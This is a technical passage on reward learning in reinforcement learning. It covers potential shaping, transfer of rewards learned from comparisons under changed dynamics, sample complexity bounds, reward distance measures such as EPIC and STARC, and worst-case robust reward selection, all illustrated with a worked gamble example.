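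Skalse and colleagues also note that their result relies on rewards that depend on the successor state. Writing rewards as R(s,a) does not always remove the problem. In the expanded gamble, the agent collects 12.2 in the state "won" or −11.1 in the state "lost". If the odds are even, swapping the rewards leaves every noisy policy unchanged. But if the chance of winning is 0.6, "risk" is worth about 2.6 with the original rewards and −1.6 with the swapped ones.

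Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu et al., 2017) tries to learn a transferable reward from behaviour alone. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions from those of the learner's current policy. The classifier scores each transition by g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to capture the reward and h any shaping. Kang shows that this separation works only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the expert's data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. The gamble violates the second condition because its dynamics are random.

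Comparisons of whole runs avoid the problem in the gamble because they leave only the constant k undetermined. Changing k shifts the rewards for playing safe, winning and losing equally, so at the new odds "risk" is better by 2.6 whatever k is. More generally, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that reward functions related by potential shaping remain equivalent when the dynamics change, because shaping changes a run's return only by the potential of its initial state. Similarly, if people's choices have revealed the rewards for useful and useless pages in a language model's web searches, a designer can reuse those rewards after the search engine improves.

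Watching the agent in several environments can also reveal the missing rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 0.1 chooses "risk" 51% of the time at even odds and 56% of the time when the chance of winning is 0.6. With the reward for playing safe set to 0, these two probabilities give the two equations above with L = 2.6, so the rewards are 11 and −10. This method requires control over the odds, whereas comparisons reveal the same rewards in a single environment.

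### Where transfer fails

Comparisons give no information about transitions that never happened in the original process. Suppose that in the new process, playing safe leads to the state "lose" one time in ten. The learner has no data on R(s0, safe, lose), so the value it uses depends on how its model generalises. If the learner assumes that losing is equally bad after either action, it can use −10, but this assumption does not come from people's choices.

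In a deterministic process, this limit removes most of the advantage of comparisons. Each action has only one successor, so any change in the transition probabilities introduces a transition that was impossible before. Within the part of the process that the data covered, the learned rewards are still reliable if the designer removes an action or changes where runs begin, but not if an existing action leads to a different state.

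The discount factor also has to stay the same. Suppose a designer adds a second action, "stop", to t0, which ends the run with a reward of 2.4. With γ = 0.9, continuing to s0 is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.45, slightly more than stopping. With γ = 0.5, continuing is worth only 2.25, so the agent should stop. In the equivalent rewards with k = 5, the reward for continuing is 1.5, the reward for stopping is −2.6, and the average reward for "risk" is −4.5. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth −2.55 and is still the better choice. But with γ = 0.5 it is worth −0.75, so the agent continues when it should stop, because the shaping terms were calculated with γ = 0.9 and no longer cancel. Comparisons of fragments avoid this problem because they determine the rewards themselves.

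### What the extra detail costs

Choosing a policy requires only the average reward of each action, but comparisons of outcomes measure the reward for each successor separately. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the average advantage of "risk" over "safe", which is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.25. It needs about 6,400 choices if it observes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 0.1. If it instead asks people with the same β to compare outcomes, it needs about 8,300 comparisons, half between a win and the safe outcome and half between the safe outcome and a loss. With about 30% more data, it also learns that winning and losing are 21 points apart.

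The extra data needed can be much greater when outcomes differ more. With rewards of 50 for winning and −49 for losing, "risk" still has an average of 0.5, and 6,400 of the agent's choices are still enough. But people would prefer the win to the safe outcome more than 99% of the time, and the learner could estimate the size of the gap only from the rare exceptions, so it would need about 229,000 comparisons. If the process has runs with returns in between, asking about those could reduce this number.

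Random sampling seldom includes rare outcomes, which becomes a problem when the dynamics change. An error of 100 points in the reward for the earlier one-in-a-thousand jackpot changes the action's average by only 0.1, so it usually matters little if the process stays the same. If a new process makes the jackpot a hundred times more common, the same error changes the average by 10. Designers who plan to reuse a reward function should choose pairs that include outcomes likely to become common later, even if those outcomes hardly matter now.

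### A bound for fixed data sets

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies a learner that has only a fixed set of n comparisons. Each comparison is between two runs drawn independently from the same policy. Every run has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the state and action, and there is no discounting.

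The learner scores a candidate reward function by its preference loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the recorded choices. With unlimited data, the true reward function has the lowest possible loss. The excess loss of a candidate is the amount by which its loss exceeds this minimum. Lemma 16 shows that the excess loss limits the error in the returns:

variance of (learned return − true return) ≤ excess loss / 2α,

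where α is half of β² times the smallest value of p(1 − p), and p ranges over the choice probabilities for all differences in return up to H.

To prove this, Ren and Xie first consider a single pair of runs. The expected loss is lowest when the candidate predicts the true difference in return, and its second derivative with respect to the predicted difference is β²p(1 − p). An error of d in the predicted difference therefore adds at least αd² to the loss. Since the two runs in a pair are independent, the average of d² over all pairs is twice the variance of the error in a single run's return.

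The variance is the right measure because an equal error in every return does not affect comparisons. In the gamble, a learned reward function that lowers all returns by 5 has an error variance of zero. Suppose instead that the learned rewards for winning and losing are 21 and −20, and that all runs start in s0, with the agent playing safe in half of them. The errors are 10 for a quarter of the runs, −10 for another quarter and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 50. The best action is unchanged, but the preference loss still penalises these errors, consistent with the earlier result that comparisons detect redistribution.

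Ren and Xie use the lemma to analyse an algorithm that learns a reward function and a policy together, and that judges a policy cautiously where the data are thin. Apart from logarithmic factors and errors from its function approximations, the leading term in the gap between its expected return and that of the best policy is proportional to

√(1 + 1/α) × H² × √(C/n).

C measures how well the data cover the best policy. For any state, action and step, we can divide the probability that the best policy reaches that state and takes that action at that step by the same probability for the policy that produced the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy always takes "risk" in s0 but only one in ten runs in the data does, C is at least 10.

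The factor H² reflects how hard it is to learn from judgements of whole runs. Ren and Xie prove that when each run comes with a single noisy numerical score, getting within ε of the best expected return can require on the order of H⁴/ε² runs. The known lower bound for data with a reward at every step is H³/ε². Their hard example is a deterministic chain with two actions at each step, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from replacing the separate rewards with one score.

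For comparisons, √(1 + 1/α) is described as a constant of the preference model, but it grows rapidly with the length of the run. With β = 1, it is about 210 for runs of 10 steps and 31,000 for runs of 20 steps. This is because, as with the larger gamble, choices between very different returns carry almost no information about the size of the difference. The bound uses the largest possible difference, so it is probably far too pessimistic when most pairs are close in return.

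Learning from comparisons is no slower, as n grows, than learning from demonstrations. If the learner chooses the reward function with the lowest preference loss from a finite list that includes the true one, the results of Ren and Xie imply that the variance of the return error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same rate for the squared error in rewards learned from demonstrations, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their error measure gives little weight to reward changes that hardly affect the fit to the demonstrations, and none to changes that leave the agent's behaviour the same, such as redistributions. The variance in the lemma does include redistributions.

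### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Researchers sometimes test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives an example in which this test misses a serious error. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner has inferred that C is better than B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

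They propose to compare the reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step replaces each reward function by a standard version that does not depend on potential shaping:

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S, A and S' are drawn at random from fixed distributions, independently of the process. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s,a,s') and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts one from the other. The potential of s' cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes what remains. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Since correlation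 ignores positive scaling, EPIC does too.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so its distance can be zero for two reward functions with different numerical values (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). *STARC* describes pseudometrics that ignore more differences than EPIC does. They convert each reward function to a standard version, which is the same for two functions exactly when the functions differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. They then remove the scale, so the distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same way.

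The suitable distance depends on where the designer will use the reward function. For the gamble at even odds, the STARC distance between the true rewards and the rewards with winning and losing swapped is zero. That is correct as long as the odds stay even, but it misses an error that matters when they change. EPIC does not depend on the transition probabilities and gives the two a nonzero distance. Both distances, like Jenner and colleagues' rule for picking representatives, ignore differences in potential between initial states.

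Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance guarantees a good policy even under new dynamics. If an agent maximises R' instead of R, the expected return it loses under R is at most

16K × (size of R) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where K is larger when the chosen distribution rarely includes the transitions that the optimal policies make. For a uniform distribution, K can be as large as the number of possible triples (s,a,s'). The gamble has five states and up to two actions, which makes 50 triples. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 8,000 times the size of R times the distance, so it is useful only for extremely small distances. Gleave and colleagues also report that EPIC predicted how well policies performed after training, which is better evidence for its practical value than the bound.

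EPIC has a further weakness for rewards learned from comparisons. Its formula combines states and actions at random, including combinations that cannot occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. In the gamble, R(s0, safe, win) would affect the distance even though the learner could not have learned its value from any comparison. A discrepancy in that value matters only to a designer who expects the transition to occur after deployment.

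Potential shaping can also make a learned reward function easier to understand. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* represents the potential with a neural network and trains it to minimise a chosen quantity, such as the total size of the rewards. In the earlier maze, the learned rewards might differ on every square even though the true reward function gives a single reward at the exit. A suitable potential would recover that simpler version. If the potential is k-initial, the simplified rewards predict the same choices between runs.

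### Choosing for the worst case

When several reward functions fit the data, most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli criticise this practice in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They also argue that the framework of Skalse and colleagues is too coarse, because it shows whether an ambiguity could cause harm but not how much.

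One proposal is for the learner to consider every reward function that fits the data. For each possible decision, the learner finds the largest loss that any of these functions would imply, then makes the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. That smallest worst-case loss is called the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

In the gamble, this measures how much the extra information from comparisons is worth. Suppose again that playing safe is worth 0 and every reward is between −20 and 20. The learner has observed a Boltzmann-rational agent at even odds and must choose a policy for a 60% chance of winning. The average for "risk" could be anywhere between −3.4 and 4.4, so always taking "risk" could lose 3.4 points compared with the best action, and always playing safe could lose 4.4. The most cautious policy takes "risk" 56% of the time and loses at most 1.92 points on average,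 whichever possible reward is correct. If the learner has comparisons of whole runs instead, it knows that the average is exactly 2.6, so it can always take "risk" and lose nothing, which reduces the uninformativeness for this decision from 1.92 to 0.

These figures depend on the assumed limit on the rewards. With a limit of 100 instead of 20, the worst-case loss from the agent's behaviour would be 9.94 points. The method also gives the most extreme reward functions as much influence as the plausible ones. Lazzati and Metelli choose it because they assume no probability distribution over the candidates. A designer with good reason to think that people prefer winning to losing could rule out the swapped rewards, which would make "risk" the obvious choice at the new odds.

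If the task is to output a reward function rather than a policy, the most cautious answer may not fit the data. Suppose the only two candidates for the rewards for winning and losing are (11, −10) and (−10, 11). The pair that minimizes the larger of its distances to the two candidates is (0.5, 0.5). A learner that reported this pair would certainly be wrong, because it gives winning and losing the same reward and each candidate favors one of them. But its error would be smaller than if it had picked the wrong candidate.

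Finding the worst case can be difficult in larger problems. Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the task of assessing how much better one policy is than another, and they prove bounds on the data and computation it needs. For other tasks, whether the worst case can be computed efficiently depends on the data and the decision.
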